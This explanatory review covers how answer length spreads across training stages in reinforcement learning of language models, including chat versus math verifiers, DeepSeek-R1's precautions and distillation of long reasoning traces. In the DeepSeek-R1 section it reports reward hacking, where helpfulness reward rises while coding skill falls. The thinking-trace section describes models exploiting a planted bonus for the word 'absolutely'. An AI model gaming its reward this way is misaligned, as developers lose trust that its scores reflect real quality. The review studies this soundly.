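A math stage after chat training lowered the length-controlled win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%. The evidence that the verifier caused this drop by making the chat answers short again is weak. The measure already adjusts for length, so shorter answers alone should not lower it much. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose slightly after the same math stage, and a stage of web questions lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than one point. The researchers measured length only in the single-stage runs, so it is unclear whether the math stage shortened the chat answers.

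On AlpacaEval, the two models that finished with chat training scored about 50%, below both models that started with it. But the model trained on math and then chat had the highest accuracy on MATH500. All the two-stage models received twice as much training as the chat-only model, which may account for some of their gains.

### How firm the length findings are

Chat length fell from 668 tokens to about 437 under a verifier. This seems to be strong evidence that math training makes chat answers more concise, but the lengths on Arena-Hard, where the limit was 4,096 tokens, make that conclusion less certain.

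| Model | Median tokens | Mean tokens | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 613 | 1,444 | 25.6% |
| Math, verifier | 734 | 861 | 3.2% |
| Web, verifier | 740 | 819 | 2.2% |
| Math, reward model | 698 | 759 | 1.4% |
| Web with verifier, chat with reward model | 802 | 892 | 1.8% |
| Math and chat, reward model | 892 | 1,005 | 1.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 970 | 1,062 | 1.4% |

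Every trained model's answers have a lower mean length than the base model's but a higher median length. The base model's mean is high because a quarter of its answers ran until the limit cut them off. If those answers count as 4,096 tokens each, its other answers averaged about 530 tokens. The same calculation gives about 750 for the verifier runs and 1,020 for the chat run. The base model may have stopped mainly on easier prompts, which would exaggerate the difference, but on this benchmark verifier training does not appear to have made completed answers shorter.

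Runaway answers may also have raised the base model's median answer length on AlpacaEval. Its median was higher there than on Arena-Hard, while the trained models with figures for both benchmarks wrote shorter answers on AlpacaEval. Even more of the base model's AlpacaEval answers may have failed to stop, though the researchers also sampled the two sets of answers differently. If so, much of what verifier training taught the model was to end its answers, and the drop in chat answer length after training partly reflects the base model's failure to stop. The comparison between trained models is more reliable because few of their answers hit the limit. On both benchmarks, verifier training led to shorter chat answers than chat training with the reward model.

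Some of the gain in math accuracy may also come from the model learning to stop. In the chat run, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%, and formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. But the researchers counted endless repetition and similar failures as reasoning errors, so learning to end answers would reduce that count even if the model's reasoning did not improve.

The finding that length did not spread to math depends less on the base model, because the trained models can be compared with one another. However, their median lengths on MATH500 ranged from 7% below the base model's to 20% above it, so a modest effect could be present. Chat length also increased only moderately, with the chat run's median 9% above the base model's on AlpacaEval and 58% above it on Arena-Hard. A reward model with a stronger length bias, or a run of more than 60 rounds, might have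 produced a larger effect on math.

The prompts may have helped the model distinguish the two kinds of task. The math test prompts included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which clearly marks a problem as math and is usually absent from chat prompts. A math question in the middle of an ordinary conversation would be a harder test, because the model would have fewer cues to switch to the style it uses for exam problems.

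The experiment also could not show what happens to very long reasoning. The median math answer was near 500 tokens, far below the training limit of 3,072, so the limit did not constrain the typical answer. But the limit did rule out responses of 10,000 tokens or more, like those in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs, and the longest answers can grow without changing the median. Training on chat alone may also be a poor way to produce long reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* reports that reasoning behavior rarely emerged when training used only open-ended prompts.

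Most configurations also had only one training run. The researchers repeated the mixture of math and chat with a second random seed. The two runs had length-controlled win rates of 52.5% and 54.0% and MATH500 accuracies of 80.6% and 78.6%, so gaps of one or two points between other runs could easily be chance. The broad pattern in the scores also appeared on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base and on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the 8B model, for example, chat training reached a length-controlled win rate of 63.6%, while the verifier runs reached 32.5% and 35.6%. These repetitions support the findings about quality more than those about length.

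### Chat training with a thinking trace

Unlike Yin and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to think before answering chat prompts. They call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The model writes a trace and then an answer, and a Skywork reward model scores only the answer. For each thinking model, they trained a counterpart on the same prompts to answer without writing a trace. The main runs used GRPO, about 7,500 requests from real users and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

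When the researchers applied this method directly to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, both the traces and the answers got longer during training. The traces may have grown because longer planning led to better answers, or because the model learned to write more in general.

In another pair of runs, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example responses and then measured how much reinforcement learning lengthened its final answers. The average increase was 166 words without thinking and 170 words with it, so allowing the model to think made little difference.

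The resulting traces averaged only about 260 tokens, and at least some of that length was useful. When the researchers cut the traces off before 128 tokens, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 52.3% to 44.9%, though some of the drop may have come from interrupting the plan halfway. When they prompted the model to continue past 512 tokens, the win rate barely changed, at 52.6%, but the score on WildBench, another chat benchmark, continued to improve, from 38.1 to 42.7 on a scale from −100 to 100.

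A thinking model may learn an unintended preference of the reward model sooner than a non-thinking model. To test this, the researchers added a bonus to responses containing the word "absolutely." After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's responses and 19% of the non-thinking model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%. The nearly equal growth in answer length suggests that length does not follow this pattern, but length was compared only at the end of training, when a difference in speed might no longer be visible.

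Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the comparison that would be most useful for studying carry-over in a thinking model, but they report only its scores, not lengths. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, they trained on chat with the reward model, on math with a verifier, or on both in alternating batches. The thinking model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 18.8% before reinforcement learning, 19.4% after chat training, 24.7% after math training and 24.0% after the mixture. Without thinking, accuracy was 13.0% before reinforcement learning, 18.8% after chat training and 21.5% after math training. Chat training thus improved math accuracy much less when the model wrote a trace. With or without a trace, chat training fell further short of math training than it did in the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base.

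The thinking model's length-controlled win rate on chat was 52.3% after training on chat alone and 39.0% after training on the mixture. But every run lasted 120 steps, so the mixed run had half as many chat batches. Its lower score may reflect less chat training rather than interference from math.

### Length across six kinds of verifiable task

Length can also carry over between tasks that all have checkable answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* using Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The simulation problems ask the model to work out a program's inputs or outputs without running it. The reward is 1 or 0 in all six domains. A small verifier model checks the science answers because fixed rules cannot easily do so.

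The researchers took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO, first on one domain at a time and then on all 18,000 problems together. Responses could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. In the single-domain runs, responses got longer for math and science, got shorter for code, logic and tables, and hardly changed for simulation. The reward was 1 or 0 in every domain, so the effect of training with a verifier on length depends on the task and on how the model approaches it at the start.

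Training on logic alone steadily shortened responses. In the joint run on all six domains, the model's logic responses first got longer and then shorter. The other domains are the likely cause, because the logic problems and their reward were the same in both runs. Responses to table problems stayed short even in the joint run, so the effect did not reach every domain.

This is more direct evidence of carry-over than anything in the chat experiments, but it concerns only verifiable tasks, and the extra length on logic did not last. Cheng and colleagues compared the two runs after the same number of logic problems. At any such point, the joint run had processed six times as many problems in total and gone through about six times as many updates. Some of the difference in logic length could therefore come from the amount of training as well as from the other tasks.

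## DeepSeek-R1: length-matched preference data and a late, short preference phase

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in January 2025. Its developers trained it with rule-based verifiers on math, code, science and logic, and with learned reward models on general requests. As precautions with the learned rewards, they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, had the helpfulness model score only the final answer, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. R1's final answers were fairly short, but the developers published no comparison showing whether the precautions were the reason. None of the precautions penalizes a long thinking trace.

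Most of the details come from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published the work as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

### The stages in order

The developers first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, by training the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base on reasoning problems with only rule-based rewards for correctness and format. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The developers left out learned reward models because they had found that long training runs can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers want.

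R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. To train R1, the developers started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base:

1. They fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of long reasoning. Each example ended with a readable summary, which is the final answer the user sees.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with rule-based rewards and a bonus for keeping the trace in one language.
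3. They used the resulting model to write reasoning examples, added general ones, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the total of about 800,000.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, first to reasoning problems and then to reasoning and general requests together.

R1 therefore already wrote long traces before the final stage began. Any effect of the preference rewards on length came on top of that.

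### Which prompts get which reward

The prompt determines the scorer, as it does in Olmo 3. The revised version lists these collections for reinforcement learning:

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
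| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

The developers write the total reward for a batch as a sum:

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

The reasoning term comes from the rules. The general term is the score from the helpfulness or safety model plus a reward for correct format. The language term is a bonus for keeping to one language. The formula adds all three terms, but a math problem has no helpfulness score and a request for a poem has no reference answer, so each prompt has one main scorer, with smaller terms added to it.

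R1's version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking the helpfulness model's scores would have done little to reduce its influence. Using fewer general prompts or fewer steps does reduce it, and the developers limited the steps. They do not report how they mixed the prompts in those steps, but if they sampled in proportion to the size of each collection, about 47% were general requests.

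### Preference pairs of comparable length

To train the helpfulness model, the developers collected 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning prompts and used a language model to label the preferences. They instructed it to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer, and consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise (clear and not verbose). They also asked it to look for missing information, which may favor longer answers.

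DeepSeek-R1's recipe builds on DeepSeek-V3's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding the reasoning behind each preference to the training data, to reduce reward hacking. For R1, the developers also made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole dataset.

Matching answer lengths in the preference data blocks the simplest form of length bias, in which a reward model amplifies its training data's preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues observed this amplification.

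But length can still predict which answer was chosen even when the averages are equal. Suppose that in eight of ten pairs, the chosen answer is 50 words longer than the rejected one, and in the other two it is 200 words shorter. The chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, yet the longer answer is preferred in 80% of the pairs. The developers may have matched lengths more closely, but we can't tell from their description.

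Opposite length biases can also cancel across the dataset. The preferred answer might usually be the longer one for requests for advice and the shorter one for factual questions, and a reward model could learn both patterns. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, replies to a request for advice about moving out early would still get longer, even though the dataset as a whole is balanced.

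Even close length matching within pairs could leave some length bias. An answer that lists eight suggestions is usually longer than one that lists four, so a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with more suggestions will tend to favor longer ones. Reinforcement learning can also produce answers unlike any in the preference data. The developers limited sequences to 8,192 tokens when they trained the helpfulness model, but set no limit when they used it to score R1's answers. They do not report scoring many answers to each prompt and measuring the correlation between score and length, which could have shown whether a bias remained. Fein and colleagues ran this test on other reward models.

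### Scoring the summary but not the trace

The developers had the helpfulness model score only the final summary, to focus the score on what is useful to the reader and to interfere less with the reasoning. This also removes one incentive for length, because R1 cannot raise its helpfulness score with a reasoning trace that merely looks thorough.

However, the helpfulness reward doesn't penalize long traces either. Suppose R1 writes the same summary twice, once after 500 tokens of thinking and once after 5,000. The helpfulness model gives both responses the same score, so they receive the same advantage. If longer traces lead to slightly better summaries, training makes longer traces more probable. Under R1's version of GRPO, even a tiny improvement can have this effect. NVIDIA later observed traces growing under this kind of scoring in Nemotron 3 Nano.

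Summary-only scoring doesn't protect the summary itself. If the helpfulness model still favors long answers, it can lengthen the part that users read.

The safety model, by contrast, scores the whole response, because a trace can contain harmful text even if the summary doesn't. A longer trace has more room for such text, so this reward might favor shorter traces on the harmlessness prompts. The developers report no evidence on this.

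Little else in the final stage limited the length of the reasoning traces. The reward formula has no length term. PPO implementations often subtract a penalty from the reward at each token for moving away from a reference model. The developers point out that these penalties add up over a response and so may discourage long ones. R1's GRPO avoids this effect by putting the comparison with the reference model in the loss instead. The developers also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. They acknowledge that the finished R1 still overthinks some simple questions.

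### Why preference rewards came last

The developers used only reasoning prompts for the first 1,300 steps of the final stage. They added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because they had found that more steps with a preference reward could lead to reward hacking. A figure in the appendix shows an example, in which the reward from the helpfulness model rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

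The figure is evidence that the model lost coding skill, but it does not show trace length. The drop in coding performance could have come with longer traces that ran into the token limit, shorter traces that skipped necessary steps, or traces of the same length with worse reasoning. The developers attribute reward hacking to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, and a length bias is only one possibility.

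It is still relevant to carry-over, because the helpfulness reward model was meant for general requests and had no preference data on reasoning. If training with its scores made DeepSeek-R1 worse at programming contests, the effect must have spread through the shared weights. The figure does not prove that the preference reward caused the drop, because it has no control run with the same number of extra steps and only rule-based rewards.

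In Yin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, chat training raised math accuracy. The starting points may explain the difference. Their base model may have improved partly by learning to end its answers, while R1 had already been trained extensively on reasoning and so had more reasoning ability to lose.

A short phase limits how far training can exploit any bias in the reward model, even one the developers haven't identified. But if the helpfulness model favors long summaries, 400 steps of training still push in that direction. The phase is also short only compared with the rest of the stage. For a related run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the developers used 512 responses per step. At that rate, 400 steps would involve about 205,000 responses, more than three times as many as each run in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

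### What the short summaries show

In the first version of the paper, the developers report that R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on ArenaHard and 2,218 characters on AlpacaEval 2.0, and conclude that R1 avoids introducing length bias when GPT models judge its answers. The corresponding passage in the revised version omits both the figures and the conclusion.

These summaries are not especially long. All the models that Yin and colleagues trained had higher average token counts on Arena-Hard, though the comparison is rough because models differ in how they split text into tokens.

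The developers' claim is about evaluation, where it has some support. They gave the judge only the summaries, so long reasoning traces could not raise R1's scores. R1's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 87.6%. On January 24, 2025, it shared first place in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Its strong chat results therefore probably don't come from length alone. Its 92.3% win rate on ArenaHard is not adjusted for length, but the moderate length of the summaries makes a large distortion less likely.

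The figures are much weaker evidence about whether the training rewards had a length bias, because they describe only the finished model. Summaries could have grown to 689 tokens from an average of 500 before the preference phase, or shrunk from 900. The figures also exclude the thinking traces, where scoring only the summary leaves the most room for growth.

Fine-tuning could also explain the short summaries. For the first stage, the developers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a clean, concise solution to go with each trace. They also prepared examples of simple arithmetic to keep answers to easy questions short. R1 may have learned its summary style from such examples before any preference reward applied. To separate the explanations, the developers would need to repeat the final stage with a helpfulness model trained on pairs that weren't matched for length, then compare the lengths of both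 summaries and traces. They could test the other safeguard, scoring only the summary for helpfulness, with a run in which the helpfulness model scored the whole response.

### One mixed stage in DeepSeek-V3.2

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the developers no longer saved preference rewards for the end of training. They trained on reasoning, agent and general tasks together in a single stage that lasted thousands of steps. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, this balances performance across tasks and avoids the forgetting that often occurs when developers train on one kind of task after another.

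The developers replaced R1's limit on preference training with different controls. The length penalty applies to reasoning and agent tasks, where rules determine the main reward. The developers describe no such penalty for general tasks, where a generative reward model scores answers against rubrics and may favor longer ones. A penalty on math could also shorten chat replies, since the same weights produce both, but the developers don't report the lengths needed to check this.

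They also dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, so a small length penalty now has only a small effect. If four correct math answers earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 because the last is too long, the long answer has an advantage of −0.075 instead of −1.73. A slight preference for length in the chat scores likewise has less influence on each update. But the balance between general tasks and math now depends on the scale of the rubric scores, which the developers do not report.

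The formula still divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues identified remains. The explicit length penalty may offset it.

The developers published no run that changes only the length penalty. The closest is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that they trained with a reduced penalty to explore longer thinking. They report that it performs as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, but they also trained it only on reasoning tasks and added data and rewards for mathematical proofs, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Their choice to reduce the penalty still suggests that they expected it to hold back performance on hard problems.

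### Separate specialists in DeepSeek-V4

For their next series, the developers dropped mixed reinforcement learning altogether. As they describe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they trained more than ten specialists for different domains, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist gives to each possible next token. The loss is

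L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the final model, π_Eᵢ is specialist *i*, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The aim is for the final model to follow the math specialist on math and the coding specialist on code.

The method could help contain carry-over, because the choice to stop writing is among the probabilities that the final model learns to match. Suppose a math solution is complete, and the math specialist would stop with a probability of 90%, but the final model would stop with a probability of only 30%. Counting only the choice between stopping and continuing, the divergence is

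0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

Training reduces this number by making the final model more likely to stop, a correction that a rule-based verifier doesn't provide. If learning from a wordy chat specialist made the final model's math answers longer, the math specialist's probabilities would shorten them again.

Distillation also passes on any length bias a specialist has learned. If a writing specialist's reward favors long replies, the final model learns to write long replies to similar prompts. The developers state that distillation avoids much of the performance loss that mixed reinforcement learning can cause, but they do not compare the lengths of the specialists' responses with the final model's.

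Length control in V4 also depends on the reasoning mode. The models have a non-thinking mode and two levels of thinking, and the developers trained the specialists with a different length penalty and context window for each. Long traces can therefore be acceptable in the most thorough mode without being encouraged in quick replies. The developers do not give the sizes of the penalties.

For tasks that rules cannot easily check, the developers stopped using conventional reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model in training acts as its own generative reward model and judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers report that this makes scoring robust and requires few human labels, but they do not report whether the judge favors longer answers.

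A generative reward model can still have a length bias even though it writes out its judgements. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this bias as a known problem. In one test, the researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, each with a different generative reward model. One reward model had learned only from which answer people preferred, while the other had also learned from their written feedback. Training with the second led to shorter responses and a win rate that was 12.92 percentage points higher on average across several judges. The way a generative reward model is trained can affect the length of the answers it encourages.

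Training a model as a judge could also change how much it writes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports an earlier test of a DeepSeek judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. After reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, its judgements grew most on reasoning tasks, barely grew on chat and became slightly shorter on safety. The test measured the length of judgements, so it does not show whether V4's training as a judge lengthens its answers to users.

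## Reasoning traces reused as training data

Developers often reuse long math solutions as fine-tuning examples for a model that also answers chat prompts, so these solutions can affect its chat replies even if no reward favors long chat replies. DeepSeek built both R1 and DeepSeek-V3 partly in this way. In one of DeepSeek's tests, such data nearly doubled the length of math answers. Fine-tuning on math traces can also bring reasoning habits into replies to ordinary requests, but there is less evidence about the length of those replies because researchers have mostly measured their accuracy and word choice.

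### A correctness filter lets long answers through

In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker tests them, and developers discard those that fail. Training another model on the remaining responses is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Suppose a reasoning model answers the prompt about the first hundred odd numbers six times. The lengths here are hypothetical.

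| Response | Tokens | Final answer | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 10,000 | Kept |
| B | 700 | 9,900 | Discarded |
| C | 900 | 10,000 | Kept |
| D | 1,600 | 10,000 | Kept |
| E | 2,400 | 10,100 | Discarded |
| F | 4,800 | 10,000 | Kept |

The six responses average 1,787 tokens, and the four correct ones average 1,905. If the wrong answers had been longer, as they often are, the filter would have lowered the average but still kept response F.

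Response F also has the most influence on training, with 63% of the total weight if fine-tuning weights every token in the four examples equally. The model also learns when to stop from these examples. Suppose response A ends as soon as it reaches the correct answer, 10,000, while C, D and F go on to check it. A model that fitted these examples exactly would continue past the first correct answer 75% of the time, although stopping there would have been right in every case.

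Actual samples also vary widely in length. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, answer each of a set of math problems ten times. Among the correct responses, the shortest for each problem averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest averaged 2,259. A developer who keeps one correct response per problem can therefore more than double the length of the training data by choosing the longest instead of the shortest.

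Whether the model also writes long replies in chat depends on what else is in the fine-tuning set. If the set includes short replies to chat prompts, the model can learn to answer those briefly and math prompts at length. A set that contains only math gives the model no examples of when to be brief.

### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

R1's developers used rejection sampling after the first stage of reinforcement learning to collect about 600,000 correct responses to reasoning prompts. Where rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* includes example instructions for this judge, which cover correctness and do not mention length.

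The developers also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because these were hard to read. A trace of 10,000 tokens can still pass if its paragraphs are short, because the paragraph rule doesn't limit the trace's total length.

The other examples, roughly 200,000, cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. Many came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set. The developers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before its answer for some of these tasks, but gave no trace for simpler queries such as "hello." One published example, a response to a request for a short poem with a set ending, starts with a trace about the theme.

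| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

General requests make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, so math and code would dominate the training if every token counted equally. But the general examples are less than a quarter as long as the math examples, so the set teaches the model to write less on general requests. The greetings without a trace teach it that some prompts need no reasoning. The developers do not say how many such examples there are or test the model without them.

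The fine-tuning transferred reasoning ability without using a reward. After training on the 800,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 78.1% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 74.0% for the model after the first stage of reinforcement learning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 62.1%, compared with 55.8%. These scores do not show how much the traces lengthened responses to general requests. The response lengths of the finished R1 do not show this either, because they also reflect the final stage of reinforcement learning.

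### DeepSeek-V3's shortened version of R1's reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 learned from an internal version of R1 before R1's public release. It answers without a separate thinking trace, so any length it picks up goes into the text that the user reads. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, R1's responses were accurate but suffered from "overthinking, poor formatting, and excessive length." The developers therefore did not use them directly as the final training data. They trained an expert model for each domain, such as math or code, and had it write new responses:

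1. They fine-tuned the expert on two versions of each problem. One paired the problem with an ordinary response. The other paired it with R1's response and added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, which asked for reflection and verification.
2. They trained the expert with reinforcement learning for hundreds of steps. It learned to combine the two styles and to use R1's reasoning patterns even without the system prompt.
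3. They sampled responses from the expert and used rejection sampling to select the data for DeepSeek-V3. The aim was to keep R1's accuracy in more concise responses.

To measure the effect of this data, the developers fine-tuned two versions of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, one on short reasoning examples and the other on the experts' responses. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Fine-tuning data | MATH-500 accuracy | Average length | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Average length |
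|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 74.6% | 769 | 31.1% | 718 |
| Experts' responses | 83.2% | 1,510 | 37.4% | 783 |

The lengths are probably in tokens. Math answers became 96% longer and accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points, while code answers became only 9% longer and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. Much of the gain on code therefore came without much extra length. On math, the added length may have contributed to the accuracy gain, but the test cannot show how much of that length was necessary.

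The experts' responses were supposed to be concise, so even shortened reasoning data can make a model write much more. The developers chose their settings for DeepSeek-V3 to balance accuracy against length. They did not include a version of DeepSeek-V2.5 trained on R1's original responses, which would have shown how much the experts reduced length. Chen and colleagues found that the released R1 averaged 2,704 tokens on the same benchmark. That suggests a considerable reduction, but R1 is a different and more accurate model.

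The test also doesn't cover chat. DeepSeek-V2.5 generated DeepSeek-V3's training examples for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. Because these examples did not come from R1, they may have kept chat replies short while math answers grew longer.

The two kinds of data later became less separate. DeepSeek-V3, which had been trained on R1's math and code data, generated traces for some of the general requests in R1's fine-tuning set. R1's reasoning style could therefore have spread to general requests through DeepSeek-V3, without a learned reward model. This is an inference from the order of the training stages, and the published results do not test it.

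### Long traces on simple questions

Chen and colleagues asked models, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" Reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving 13 solutions in total and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals along the way.

The same pattern appeared on larger sets of problems. On ASDIV, a set of elementary school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 845 tokens and got 97.1% right, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model from Meta, averaged 166 tokens and got 95.6% right. When a reasoning model's response contained the correct answer, the first solution in the response was already correct more than 92% of the time.

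Both reasoning models gave more solutions on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, although harder problems took more tokens. This suggests that the models rechecked their answers out of habit and did not adjust this well to difficulty. A model trained on their responses could learn to recheck in the same way.

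More recent benchmarks extend the question beyond math. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days* (2025) notes that earlier studies focused mainly on science and math, and compares models across subjects and levels of difficulty. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests 33 models and counts the thinking tokens they use on simple queries. Most thinking models used more than 1,300. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 used between 1,373 and 1,632, and Mistral's Magistral used more than 3,300. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used only 154, and o3 used 235.

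The OpenAI results show that a reasoning model doesn't have to write a thousand tokens before it answers an easy question. But the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify what makes traces long. The length might come from training with a verifier, from the way the loss treats long responses, or from copied examples. The benchmark also scores accuracy on its simple queries, so it tests questions with known answers rather than requests for advice or a poem.

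### Learning math from traces or from a verifier

A controlled experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of copied traces. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. One was trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The other two were fine-tuned on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one on solutions written in thinking mode and the other on solutions written in non-thinking mode.

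The researchers then tested the models on math and on four benchmarks that they class as non-reasoning. The four cover answering conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) and detecting made-up facts (HaluEval).

| Training | Math average | Non-reasoning average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7% | 45.7% | 69.2% |
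| Fine-tuning, thinking solutions | 49.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, non-thinking solutions | 32.3% | 29.0% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning on math did not harm performance on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on thinking solutions improved math performance almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it cut the average score on non-reasoning tasks by more than half. Fine-tuning on non-thinking solutions also caused a large drop, so long traces cannot be the only cause of the drop.

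Some of the loss may reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. On HaluEval, the model fine-tuned on thinking solutions scored 2.3%. Guessing at random between factual and made-up would score about 50%, so the model probably often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't recognize. This could happen if the model started to reason in text where the program accepted only a one-word answer.

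One of the paper's examples shows reasoning habits appearing in the response to an ordinary request. The prompt asks for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, with the title in double angular brackets. The researchers compared each token of a trained model's response with the base model's ranking of possible next tokens. For the model fine-tuned on thinking solutions, the ranking had changed for 158 tokens, including many instances of "Wait," along with "Hmm" and "Alternatively." For the model trained with reinforcement learning, it had changed for only 14, mostly related to the task.

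This is the most direct evidence that math traces can affect chat, but it is a single example, and the count of changed tokens does not measure length. The words do suggest that the model had started to reason at length about the email. To show that it writes more on chat prompts in general, researchers would need to compare the lengths of traces and answers across many such requests.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than fine-tuning because the model learns from its own responses instead of imitating another model's text. On IFEval, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model was 0.283 after fine-tuning on non-thinking solutions and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. But the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, was also 50 times higher for fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would try several learning rates for each method,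 since fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's other abilities.

The results agree with those of Yin and colleagues, who found that training on math with a verifier did not make chat answers longer than training on chat with a reward model did. A verifier may thus have little effect on the chat answers of the model it trains, while that model's solutions affect the chat answers of the next model trained on them. Math-only fine-tuning is an extreme case, though, and the fine-tuning sets for R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also contained general examples, which could counteract the effect.

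### Shortening the data

Chen and colleagues tried to shorten QwQ-32B-Preview's responses by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct response to each prompt, but this had almost no effect. They then tried preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO) and a variant of it, SimPO, using the shortest correct response as the preferred one and the longest as the rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

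They also shortened the preferred responses. One version ended after the first correct solution, and another also kept the second so that the model would still learn to check its work. The table gives the results on MATH500.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Fine-tuning on the shortest response | 93.2% | 2,360 |
| DPO, shortest response preferred | 94.0% | 1,930 |
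| SimPO, shortest response preferred | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| SimPO, cut after first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| SimPO, cut after second correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |

The shortest responses were 27% shorter than the model's usual responses to the training problems, but fine-tuning on them shortened its responses on MATH500 by only 2%. The shortest responses still contained 2.5 solutions on average, so the model still learned to continue after its first answer. Fine-tuning also does not directly penalize long responses, whereas preference training makes them less likely relative to short ones.

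The starting model may also matter. QwQ-32B-Preview already tended strongly to write long traces. DeepSeek-V2.5 did not, and a change in its fine-tuning data nearly doubled the length of its math answers. Choosing the shortest samples might therefore work better for a model that has not yet learned to write long traces, such as a base model, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

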